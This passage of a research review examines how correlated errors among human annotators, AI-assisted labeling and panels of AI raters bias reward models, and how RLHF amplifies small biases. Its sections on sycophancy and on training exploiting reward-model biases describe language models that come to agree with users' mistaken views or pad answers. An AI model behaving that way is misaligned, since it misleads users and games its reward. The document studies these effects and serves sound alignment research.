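An AI rater may hide disagreement among people. *Diverging Preferences* applied a standard evaluation prompt to MultiPref and found that the AI picked a winner in 73.8% of pairs on which people disagreed and 73.1% of pairs on which they largely agreed. When one answer in a disputed pair complied with a request and the other refused, the AI chose the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%.

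### Crowdworkers and experts

In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) tested whether labels depend on whom a developer hires. Two ordinary crowdworkers and two screened experts had labeled each of the 10,461 comparisons in MultiPref, which involved answers from six models. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of comparisons, so an expert "majority" often depended on an arbitrary tie-breaking rule. Depending on the rule, the crowd and expert majorities chose opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8% of comparisons.

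To avoid this problem, Jha focused on the 2,885 comparisons where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too. The crowdworkers' label differed from the experts' on 23.6% of these, counting a tie as a label, and the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2%. Jha found similar rates in another dataset, MT-Bench, where the benchmark's authors and recruited experts gave different labels on 30.5% of 246 comparable cases and chose opposite winners on 8.5%.

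Random mistakes can also make two unanimous pairs disagree, so these figures do not by themselves show that the groups have different standards. If four annotators from a single group were each right 82% of the time, erred independently, and were split into two pairs, the pairs would disagree on about 9% of the comparisons where both were unanimous. One way to separate the explanations is to look at comparisons that split two against two. If group membership makes no difference, the crowdworkers should oppose the experts in one third of these. A higher share would suggest that members of a group lean the same way.

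Despite the disagreements on individual comparisons, both groups ranked the six models in exactly the same order. Jha warns that this stability depends on how few models there are. Switching from experts to crowdworkers moved a model's win rate by a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points, and two neighboring models were only 0.8 points apart. They had a 38% chance of changing places. If the same range of win rates contained more models, evenly spaced, the chance that at least one would move rises quickly:

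| Models in the ranking | Gap between neighbors | Chance that the ranking changes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 28% |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 86% |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 99.97% |

The calculation assumes that the shifts are independent across models and roughly follow a bell curve, and six models are barely enough to test either assumption. If the groups' disagreements favored no model, chance would move each win rate by roughly one point, because each model appears in about 3,500 comparisons. The observed figure is 1.9 points, which is still some evidence of a systematic difference between crowdworkers and experts. These comparisons would not reveal a mistake that both groups make.

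Jha also asked three open AI models to judge a sample of the comparisons. Among comparisons where a model gave the same answer whichever response came first, all three agreed more with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. An AI rater's reported agreement with humans therefore depends partly on which humans the developer hired. Jha suggests, but did not test, that the models had learned from crowdworkers' preferences. Another possibility is that some of the crowdworkers used AI.

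### Why most datasets cannot reveal dependence

Jha tried to repeat the analysis on two more datasets, PRISM and HelpSteer2, but could not. In PRISM, only one participant judged each conversation, so no two people judged the same item. HelpSteer2's original release contained combined scores without annotators' identities. *Diverging Preferences* has released HelpSteer2's individual annotations, which makes some tests possible.

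The correlation between two annotators' errors depends on how often both are wrong about the same pair of responses, so it can't be measured if they never label the same pair. If each is right 70% of the time on separate pairs, they might have made all the same mistakes or none of the same mistakes on shared pairs, and their records would look identical either way. Collecting more labels without overlap would not help.

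Overlapping labels are useful only if the developer keeps them separate. A published majority label does not show whether the vote was three to two or unanimous. Individual labels without identities show how often votes split, but not whether certain people repeatedly make the same mistakes. An analyst who wants to study errors rather than agreement also needs a trusted answer for at least some pairs.

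Even in the better datasets, any two annotators label few of the same comparisons. MultiPref has four labels per comparison, which gives six pairs of annotators per comparison and about 63,000 across the dataset. But its 189 annotators can form 17,766 different pairs, so each pair would share only three or four comparisons on average. With HelpSteer2's 1,000 annotators, most pairs would share none. Researchers can use such data to estimate average dependence between annotators, but not to reliably identify particular annotators who influence each other.

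A dataset with one label per item can still show whether each person's ratings are consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for PRISM participants who had responded to two prompts with similar meanings. In about 20% of these cases, their scores differed by at least 15 points, and these larger gaps averaged 34 points. This suggests some preferences were unstable, but it does not show whether different people's scores moved in the same direction.

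### Undisclosed use of AI

Annotators can get AI suggestions even if the developer never shows them any, because they can paste the task into a chatbot. If several do this, the chatbot becomes a common cause of their ratings that is missing from the developer's records.

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, gave workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a text to summarize. They estimated from keystrokes and a classifier for AI text that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated that around 30% did. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut AI use by about half. The AI-assisted summaries were good but resembled one another.

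Other researchers have noticed the same problem. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports signs of AI in up to 45% of submissions to one laboratory's studies. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had seen answers they believed came from AI, and 14 of the 44 had noticed very similar answers from different workers. Six had kept suspected AI answers in their data without special treatment.

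The newest figures on suspected AI use differ widely between platforms. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in July and August 2025, with about 50 people on each. They flagged participants who both copied survey text and pasted in outside text, who pasted something for every written answer, or who admitted using AI. These criteria flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. They flagged nobody in another Prolific group that had been asked not to use AI.

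The flagged answers show how a chatbot can make people's responses alike. Asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of 46 suspected AI users named a scientist or technologist, most often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with only one of the other 153 participants. About 41% of participants in the Mechanical Turk sample also had closely related internet addresses, which could mean that some of them were working together.

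Fully automated respondents seem much rarer than people who get help from AI. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (April 2026) tested 5,200 respondents on ten platforms. It detected automated agents in 11% to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% elsewhere, and most of the agents looked like old-fashioned scripted bots. Prolific funded the study and built its detector. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports the political scientist Sean Westwood's objection that outsiders cannot verify the results because Prolific has not released the detector.

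None of these studies measured AI use in preference labeling. Most detection methods look for copied or unusual text, but a preference label is a single click. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* that AI-text detectors are therefore poorly suited to such labels. Xu and Malkin do not know whether their participants used AI for multiple-choice questions. Of the participants they suspected of using AI, 67% answered a simple comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of the others, although leading chatbots answered it correctly. Some of those suspected may have used AI only for writing and clicked through the other questions.

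Annotators on preference projects also work under different conditions. Community Alignment's annotators earned $28 to $90 an hour, far more than most crowdworkers, so they may have had more to lose if caught using a chatbot. But a chatbot would also save them more work, because comparing two long answers takes much more effort than answering a survey question about drones.

Suppose some annotators copy every label from one model that is exactly as accurate as they are, and the rest work alone. As with the shared suggestion, the correlation between two randomly chosen annotators' errors is the square of the share who copy. Five annotators are then worth 4.9 independent ones if 8% copy, 3.7 if 30% copy, and only 1.3 if 83.7% copy. Even with one label per pair, copying would bias the dataset toward the model's preferences.

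### Correlated errors in panels of AI raters

If annotators consulted different models, their errors would be less alike, but perhaps not by much. Kohli tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,000 items from each of four datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose the better of two explanations, and in RewardBench, the better of two answers to a prompt. A hundred people had labeled each item in the first three datasets, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct.

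| Dataset | Effective number of raters | Majority right | Prediction if independent | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.2 | 72.0% | 94.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.4 | 77.7% | 91.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.5 | 88.7% | 96.3% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 2.0 | 92.7% | 99.5% | 95.5% |

On MNLI, all nine models were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Their unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time, whereas with independent errors they would almost always be right. In every dataset, the best single model was about as accurate as the majority vote or better, but a developer would need reference answers to identify it.

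Kohli predicted what independent raters would achieve by first sorting the items into three levels of difficulty, based on how much people disagreed about them. For each level, Kohli estimated how often each model confused one label with another, then simulated models that made those mistakes independently. Difficulty for people explained only about 7% of the 22-point gap on MNLI, or 13.5% with ten levels. Some of the rest may still come from items that people find easy but models find hard, which this method does not fully account for.

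Choosing models from different companies reduced the correlation between their errors only slightly. On MNLI, the average correlation was 0.39 for models from different families and 0.44 for models from the same family. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike, and the effective number fell from 2.18 to 1.94.

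Other aggregation methods did not solve the problem either. The Dawid–Skene model was 70.7% accurate on MNLI, which was worse than a simple majority. It did best on AlphaNLI, where its 89.5% accuracy closed about a tenth of the gap. Using the measured correlations to weight the models closed a fifth of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found similar dependence among raters judging preference pairs. Their main panel had ten AI raters, made from five small open models with two prompts each. On 1,133 RewardBench pairs, the average correlation between raters' errors was 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent raters. On two other preference datasets, they were equivalent to 3.4 and 2.9.

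More capable models shared a larger proportion of their errors. On 400 RewardBench pairs, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right about 92% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. When one of them was wrong, another was also wrong roughly 60% of the time, compared with the 8% expected if their errors were independent. The three were equivalent to 1.4 independent raters. A panel of six leading models and five small ones was equivalent to 3.8, but because the small models were less accurate, its majority vote was right on only 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

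Mistakes in the reference labels could account for part of these correlations. If a reference label is wrong, every rater who gives the right answer appears to make the same error. If 4% of reference labels were wrong and each rater independently made real mistakes on 4% of pairs, the raters would appear to be right 92% of the time, with a correlation of 0.46 between their errors, even though their real mistakes are independent. Hossain and colleagues found that reversing up to 10% of reference labels barely changed their estimate for the main panel. But the raters in that panel were right only 63% of the time, so wrong reference labels would affect their results far less than those of the leading models. The same caution applies to Kohli's figures, because on 22 of the 51 MNLI items that all nine models got "wrong", fewer than half of the people supported the "correct" answer.

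Dependence between votes can also make weak evidence look conclusive. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 pairs from one RewardBench category and tested whether the panel significantly preferred one set of answers. The result was significant in 79% of samples when they treated the ten votes on each pair as separate observations, and in 52% when they treated each pair as one observation. In 28% of samples, only the test that counted every vote separately was significant. That share was 22% for questions about factual accuracy and at most 2% for mathematics and precise instructions.

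### The comparison with people

Kohli reports that panels of ten human labels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent raters on the three datasets with 100 human labels per item, roughly twice as many as the AI panel. But Kohli drew each item's ten labels at random from its 100, rather than following the same people from one item to the next. With nine labels, to match the AI panel, the human panels would be worth about 3.9 to 5.5.

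This method cannot show whether annotators influenced one another. If 30 of the 100 labels for an item are wrong, 30 people may have misread the sentence separately, or one person may have misread it and 29 copied the mistake. In both cases, a random draw of ten labels contains three wrong ones on average. The draw also mixes labels from different people, so it hides whether any two annotators make the same mistakes on item after item. The only correlation it can detect is that some items have more wrong labels than others, which could equally be due to difficulty, a confusing guideline or copying.

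Kohli's method also favors people because it defines the correct answer to each item as their most common answer, so people as a group cannot be wrong. If 80 of the 100 people fall for the same misleading sentence, the method counts their error as the correct answer and the other 20 people as mistaken. An AI panel that also avoided the error would appear to have made a shared one.

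## What dependence does to reward models

Most preference pairs have only one label, so the reward model does the averaging that a majority vote would otherwise do. It fits one set of scores to thousands of labels on different pairs. Errors that annotators share can end up in those scores, and the developer then trains a language model to get higher scores.

### Random errors

Suppose that annotators sometimes misclick or lose concentration, so that a fraction ε of labels flip at random. Each annotator then behaves like a rater in the Crowd-BT model with a reliability of 1 − ε, and an answer with a score lead of Δr wins with probability:

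(1 − ε) × σ(Δr) + ε × (1 − σ(Δr)) = ε + (1 − 2ε) × σ(Δr)

As long as fewer than half the labels flip, this is above one half whenever σ(Δr) is, so the better answer still wins most of the time, but by a smaller margin. With 20% of labels flipped, a reward model that matches these win rates shrinks a two-point lead to 0.99 and a one-point lead to 0.57. The lead it learns can't exceed 1.39, because the worse answer always wins at least 20% of the labels.

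The leads also stop adding up. If A leads B by one point and B leads C by one point, flips reduce each of these leads to 0.57. They reduce A's lead over C from 2 to 0.99, which is less than the 1.14 that the two smaller leads add up to. No set of scores fits all three leads, so training produces a compromise. The compromise still ranks A above B and B above C if annotators compare all three pairs equally often.

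More data repairs most of this damage. For closely matched answers, flips shrink the better answer's lead in votes to 1 − 2ε of its former size. Measuring the smaller lead with the same relative precision takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, or 2.8 times as many when ε is 20%.

### Shared errors

Now suppose that no labels flip, but every annotator favors some feature f, such as length or a confident tone. If one more unit of f is worth b points to them, they prefer y₁ with probability:

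σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) + b × (f(y₁) − f(y₂)))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with r + b·f in place of r. The biased labels fit the formula as well as unbiased ones would, so the developer can't detect the bias by checking the fit. As the dataset grows, the fitted reward approaches r + b·f, plus a constant for each prompt that cancels in comparisons.

Correlation between annotators can make such a bias harder to notice. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 raters who give one label each and work in clusters of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster. These raters are equivalent to about 48 independent raters. The correlation doesn't change the size of a shared shift, say from 50% to 53%, but it raises the standard error of the average preference from the 1.6 points expected with 1,000 independent raters to 7.2 points, so the shift can't be distinguished from noise.

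A shared AI suggestion does lasting harm to the reward model when its mistakes follow a pattern in the text, for example because the AI prefers longer answers. In the worked example, the suggestion is wrong on 30% of pairs. If those pairs had nothing in common and each had one label, the dataset would look exactly like one from annotators who work alone and are right 70% of the time, and the reward model would average out the mistakes like random label flips.

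In that case, dependence can reverse a preference. In the earlier example, 60% of users prefer the shorter of two answers. When annotators follow a suggestion favoring the longer answer in half of their judgments, only 30% of labels favor the shorter one, and its fitted lead changes from +0.41 to −0.85. The shorter answer loses its majority once annotators follow the suggestion more than one time in six. If each annotator instead chose at random half the time, 55% of labels would still favor the shorter answer.

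### How training amplifies a small bias

Developers usually train the language model to earn high scores, minus a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. The penalty has a strength β and uses a measure of distance called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give the known formula for the ideal result. If π₀ is the starting model's probability of an answer, the trained model's probability is:

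π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one, and it cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt. Adding b to one answer's score therefore multiplies its odds against the other by exp(b/β). With b = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the factor is exp(2), or about 7.4.

The table applies this to a feature that appears in 10% of the starting model's answers and has no effect on their quality. The penalty strength is 0.1 throughout.

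| Bias b | Labels favoring the feature on otherwise equal pairs | Odds multiplied by | Answers with the feature after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 51% | 1.6 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 52% | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 55 | 86% |

A bias that few people would notice in the labels can thus produce an obvious bias in the language model's output. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example, the three-point shift adds 0.12 to the reward difference, which multiplies the odds by 3.3 at this penalty.

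Lowering the penalty β corrects for random error but makes shared error worse. If flips have reduced small leads to 60% of their size, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.06 restores their effect on the language model. For a shared bias of 0.2, the same change raises the factor from 7.4 to 28.

The formula describes the best possible solution to the training problem, which real training may not reach. In experiments on summarization and safety, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that three common training methods earned much less reward than the theoretical maximum for the same distance from the starting model. Best-of-N, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score, came close to the maximum. A training run may therefore amplify a bias by more or less than exp(b/β).

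### Training on swapped labels

Wu, whose choice-blindness experiment is described earlier, also tested how reward models respond to wrong labels. Wu randomly swapped the labels on 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training pairs in Anthropic's public preference dataset, then trained two kinds of reward model on the results. One was based on DeBERTa and had 86 million parameters, and the other was based on Gemma 2 and had two billion. Wu tested each model on 8,552 pairs with their original labels.

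The preferred answer's average lead halved when 16.3% of labels were swapped for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Accuracy, meaning how often the model ranked a test pair as the annotator had, barely changed at low swap rates, falling 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped. With 30% swapped, DeBERTa was still right on more than 61% of test pairs. It fell to chance only at 50%, where the labels contain no information.

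This is roughly what the formula for random flips predicts, since flips shrink leads without changing the order. But if a reward model fitted the label rates perfectly, every lead would shrink to at most 1 − 2ε of its size, so its leads would halve by 25% corruption at the latest. Gemma's figure is above that limit, perhaps partly because Wu estimated the halving points by drawing a smooth curve through only five levels of corruption.

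Changes in ranking matter more than smaller leads, because a developer can compensate for smaller leads by lowering β. With 10% of labels swapped, DeBERTa ranked 11% of test pairs differently from the version trained on the original labels. About 6% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, so the changes nearly cancelled out in overall accuracy. The share of changed rankings rose to 20% with 30% of labels swapped and 44% with half swapped. Retraining on the original labels with a new random seed would presumably change some rankings too.

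The damage depended on which labels were wrong. Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the largest leads in one test and the 30% with the smallest leads in another. Swapping the clear cases left the reward signal largely intact and changed DeBERTa's rankings on 23% of test pairs. Swapping the close calls nearly destroyed the signal and changed the rankings on 40%. Wu suggests that reward models learn disproportionately from close calls. If so, the experiments on visible labels and AI suggestions are more worrying, because people seem most likely to follow others when a judgment is hard.

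Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and used the reward models for best-of-N selection, then used the model trained on the original labels to judge the selected answers. The more labels Wu had swapped, the less selection improved the answers. With half swapped, selection did no better than picking at random.

Yet every reward model, including the one trained on half-swapped labels, gave its own selections higher scores as N grew. This would happen with any scoring method, however bad. If scores are drawn at random from a normal distribution, the highest of 64 is on average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. A rising score during optimization is therefore no evidence that the answers are improving.

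These swaps only partly imitate dependence. Random swaps are unrelated to the text, so they resemble independent carelessness. Swapping all the close calls is closer to a shared error, since the mistakes fall on one kind of pair. But no condition simulated annotators who share a preference for some feature or follow the same suggestion. The judge also can't detect errors in the original labels. If Anthropic's annotators shared a preference for long answers, the model trained on their unswapped labels would have learned it, and Wu would have counted long answers as better.

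### From agreeable raters to agreeable models

Sycophancy is a better-studied example of shared bias. Here f is 1 for an answer that endorses the user's stated view and 0 for one that doesn't. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* works out when such a bias makes a language model agree more often with users who are wrong. Under weak optimization, agreement becomes more common when agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. The size of the change also depends on the starting model, because one that almost never endorses the user's mistake produces few agreeing answers for training to promote.

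Counting how often annotators prefer agreement isn't enough to predict the direction of the change. Suppose annotators choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time on nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time on the tenth, where the user's mistake is blatant. They favor agreement on most pairs and in 54% of all labels. But the agreeing answer's reward is 0.41 points higher on each of the nine pairs and 4.60 points lower on the tenth. The average difference is −0.09, so correction has the higher average reward.

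Strong optimization can change the direction again, because it depends mostly on the highest-scoring answers. Suppose every correction scores 0.1, while 95% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 5% score 1. Corrections then have twice the average reward of agreeing answers. If the starting model agrees half the time, training with a very strong penalty (β = 10) makes it agree slightly less. With a much weaker penalty (β = 0.1), it agrees 99.8% of the time, because nearly all the probability shifts to the agreeing answers that score 1.

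To find out how common the problem is, the researchers took factual questions and added a user's mistaken suggestion, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average.

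They then used best-of-N selection. Choosing from more answers made agreement more common on prompts where the reward favored it, and correction more common on the other prompts. So the same optimization can make a language model more truthful on one question and more sycophantic on another.

These experiments started with finished reward models, so they do not show how much of the tilt came from annotators. The paper cites separate evidence from Sharma and colleagues, who analyzed human preference data. After adjusting for truthfulness and other qualities, they found that annotators were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs.

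### Averaging several reward models

A developer might train several reward models and average their scores, hoping that their errors will cancel. Suppose that model i's error on an answer is B + eᵢ, where B is the same for every model and the eᵢ are independent, with mean zero and variance s². The average of n models then has an error of B plus a random part with variance s²/n, so adding models reduces the random part but does not change B.

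Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a similar result for a language model trained on the average. As the number of reward models, n, grows, the language model's true quality approaches that of one trained on the reward models' expected score, which includes any bias they share. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the expected score is correct, the quality it approaches is that of a language model trained on the true reward.

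Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google (2023) tested averaging in *Helping or Herding?*. For each task and model size, they started with five versions of the language model T5 that differed only in the random seed for their original training, or pretraining. They trained five reward models from each version, again with different seeds. All 25 reward models learned from the same data and were about equally accurate on held-out examples of the same kind.

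The reward models disagreed more when they chose among new answers. Two models built on different versions of T5 picked a different best answer out of 16 more than half the time, both on summaries of Reddit posts and on replies from an assistant. Because the models disagreed, averaging them could help. With best-of-N selection on the summaries, a single reward model's choices beat the starting model's answers 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. Averaging five reward models built on the same version of T5 raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five built on different versions raised it to 90%.

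Averaging did not remove the errors that all the reward models shared. After reinforcement learning with an averaged reward, summaries were twice as long as before and copied much more from the original posts. Annotators had preferred slightly longer summaries, and training turned this slight preference into a large change, as expected from the exponential formula. When the reward was for factual accuracy instead, the language model learned to write short summaries with few numbers, which gave it fewer chances to make errors.

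After training, roughly 50% of the assistant's answers were lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. That increase multiplies the odds of a list by 11.5, which at β = 0.1 requires a reward advantage of only 0.24 points. Annotators' choices are an unlikely source of that advantage, since lists were no more common among preferred answers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the reward models all extrapolated in the same wrong way when training produced answers unlike those in the preference data.

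### Errors that come from the starting model

Reward models can share an error for reasons unrelated to annotators, because developers usually build them from language models that already have tendencies. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each reward model scored every possible one-word answer in its vocabulary to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

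The Llama-based models gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "friends". Earlier work by the same lead author examined a Llama-based and a Gemma-based model that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The Llama-based model gave its top scores to variations of "Freedom" and the Gemma-based model to variations of "Love". Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the original language models before any preference training. They also trained their own reward models with identical data and settings, and the difference persisted when they varied the source and amount of data.

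Wu's results suggest the same about length. The correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.16 with the original labels, 0.29 with 30% of labels swapped, and 0.15 with half swapped. Random swaps can't add a preference for length, and the labels contain no preferences when half are swapped, so some of this correlation probably came from the model or the training method.

It is therefore hard to infer problems with annotators from a reward model's faults. A reward model may favor long answers because of the annotators' labels, the language model it was built from, or both. If reward models built from different language models but trained on the same preference data share a fault, that is better evidence of a problem with the labels, though different language models also learn from much of the same text.

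### Better reward models from AI-assisted labels

The strongest counter-evidence comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a project that gave annotators a great deal of AI help and ended up with better reward models. The team collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources, checked and filtered them, and used 26 million to train eight reward models.

In the first stage, an AI gave annotators a summary of each pair that covered the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, what a good answer should contain, and a guideline for that pair. Annotators could consult search engines and AI assistants but could not leave the whole decision to an AI. Several AI models then labeled similar pairs, using human-labeled examples as guides. This stage produced about a million pairs. In the second stage, AI models and reward models filtered many millions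 more without human help.

The table compares an earlier Skywork reward model with a new one of the same size, also built on Llama 3.1.

| Benchmark | What the reward model has to do | Earlier model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | Pick answers that are objectively correct | 62.5 | 83.4 |
| JudgeBench | Pick the better answer to hard questions in mathematics, coding and other fields | 62.9 | 80.0 |
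| RM-Bench, hard part | Pick the better answer when style favors the worse one | 49.3 | 86.5 |
| PPE Preference | Predict real people's choices | 62.2 | 77.3 |

AI assistance evidently doesn't ruin preference data, since the new model averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model averaged 73.8 with almost nine times as many parameters.

A smaller experiment compared ways of labeling. A reward model trained only on initial data averaged 71.0. Adding pairs from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the average by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also saw the AI's descriptions, and 3.2 when they followed the full procedure with search engines and AI assistants. Each method used a different set of pairs, and the choice of pairs alone could shift the score by up to 0.6 points, so the smallest gain may be chance, though the largest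 is harder to explain that way.

Liu and colleagues did not test how much of that gain came from the AI assistants. The full procedure also required annotators to look up facts and to have code run before judging it. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, quoted evidence helped raters, but an AI's verdict made them more likely to repeat its mistakes. Annotators following the Skywork procedure could receive both. AI filtering without human labels raised the average by only 0.1 points.

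### Whether benchmarks could reveal inherited preferences

The Skywork results show that AI-assisted labels can teach a reward model to recognize correct answers. They are less informative about whether the labels also passed on the AI's preferences. A benchmark of mathematics and coding questions can't reveal a preference for a certain tone or way of refusing a request. The hard part of RM-Bench does test whether a reward model can look past style, but only for the styles its designers chose.

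PPE Preference is more relevant because it uses choices by people outside the Skywork project. The 15-point gain on this benchmark is good evidence that AI preferences did not completely replace human ones. But if the AI shared a bias with the people whose choices the benchmark uses, a reward model that learned that bias from the AI would also score higher.

Small biases also barely change an accuracy score. Suppose that differences in quality between benchmark answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and that half the pairs differ by one unit of some irrelevant feature. A bias of 0.2 toward the feature reverses the reward model's ranking on 2.7% of pairs. The answers in these pairs are so close in quality that unbiased people would split no more unevenly than 55 to 45, so the reward model's agreement with such people falls by only about 0.1 percentage points.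 On a benchmark of 2,985 pairs, the size of the widely used RewardBench, chance alone moves a score of 70% by about 0.8 points. Yet the same bias multiplies the odds of the feature by 7.4 during training.

More specific tests do find biases in high-scoring reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five such models, including three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. They varied the length or confidence of an answer while keeping its content the same. All five models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". When the correct answer contained such a hedge, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

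Fein and colleagues found that an older model favored wordy answers to mathematics problems, while several newer ones penalized them, sometimes enough to prefer a short wrong answer to a long correct one. The newer models' developers had selected their training data to remove the usual preference for length and had apparently overcorrected. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns of a related problem, in which correcting one bias leads training to exploit another.

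Neither paper traces these biases to AI assistance. Unaided annotators may also like confident answers, and the starting models may have contributed to them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that filtering with AI and reward models makes some bias unavoidable, and that instructing annotators to follow set criteria may underrepresent minority preferences.

Filtering by agreement could considerably strengthen a small bias. In the second stage, one filter kept a pair only if its original label matched both a reward model trained on the human-verified data and at least one other AI check. Suppose that 55% of labels on otherwise equal pairs favor the longer answer, and that the filtering models have learned this preference. They would discard the other 45%, so every remaining label would favor the longer answer. The filter strengthens correct preferences in the same way, which may be one reason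 the benchmark scores rose.

### Why held-out labels share the error

Developers commonly set aside some of their preference pairs and check how well the reward model predicts the labels. This can catch overfitting, where a model has memorized its training pairs, but not an error that annotators share, because the test labels contain it too. If annotators choose with probability σ(Δr + b·Δf), the scores that best predict their held-out choices are r + b·f.

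The test can even favor the worse model. In the earlier example, users prefer shorter answers by 60 to 40, but the annotators' AI suggestion always favors the longer one. A reward model that always prefers the longer answer matches 70% of held-out labels, while one that always prefers the shorter answer matches 30%, even though it agrees with users more often. A larger test set would make the developer more confident in the wrong choice. Holding out all the labels of certain annotators wouldn't help if those annotators saw the same suggestions as everyone else. Assisted labels made GPT-4 look like a better annotator through the same circularity.

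Eisenstein and colleagues saw signs of this problem in their evaluation. They judged their trained language models with a large reward model, which was trained on the same preference data as the smaller reward models, and with PaLM 2, a separate Google model that was not trained on this data. PaLM 2's judgments more often showed answers getting worse as training moved the language model further from its starting point than the large reward model's did. PaLM 2 has its own biases, but they were less likely to match those in the preference data.

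A lower score on held-out labels is just as hard to interpret. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work by Bu and colleagues on two methods for removing a preference for length. Both methods made reward models less accurate at predicting preferences and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favored the longer answer. The methods removed something useful if users really want long answers to those prompts, and worked as intended if the annotators were biased, but the held-out labels are the same in either case.

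New judgments on specially constructed pairs can reveal more. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) used pairs of answers generated to isolate particular biases, and compared reward models' choices with people's. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. The paper links this to patterns in the training data, which standard training seems to magnify. Because the human judgments were new, the comparison could expose preferences that the reward models had exaggerated, but not any that the new judges shared.

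## Tests of ways to detect and reduce dependence

If every annotator works under the same conditions, a developer cannot tell from the labels alone how those conditions affected them. The developer can find out by changing the conditions for some randomly chosen pairs and comparing the results.

### An audit that hides suggestions at random

Suppose that an interface normally shows an AI suggestion with every pair. An audit of its influence could work like this:

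1. Draw a random sample of pairs and toss a coin for each one to decide whether annotators will see the suggestion. Save the suggestion either way.
2. Have two randomly chosen annotators label each pair without seeing each other's labels.
3. Record who gave each label and when, the order of the answers, the version of the guidelines and everything else on the screen.
4. Compare the pairs that had a visible suggestion with those that did not.

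Assigning pairs to the two groups by coin toss makes the groups equally difficult on average, so a difference between them too large to be chance must come from the suggestion. The same design works for reviewers who normally see a colleague's label. The records can show whether a few annotators account for most of the influence, or whether it began with a new version of the interface.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) used a similar design with clinicians. Each reviewed four written cases and received AI advice on all but one, chosen at random. The unaided decisions served as a baseline.

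Hiding some suggestions might change how people treat the rest. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes an experiment on this effect, in which one group received advice on all eight tasks and another on only six. Real systems often withhold advice when the AI is unsure, so annotators might assume that a pair without a suggestion is difficult. Telling them that suggestions are hidden at random should reduce this problem.

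### How many pairs the audit needs

In the worked example, two annotators agree on 68.5% of pairs when they see the suggestion and 58% when they don't. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level, each group needs about this many pairs:

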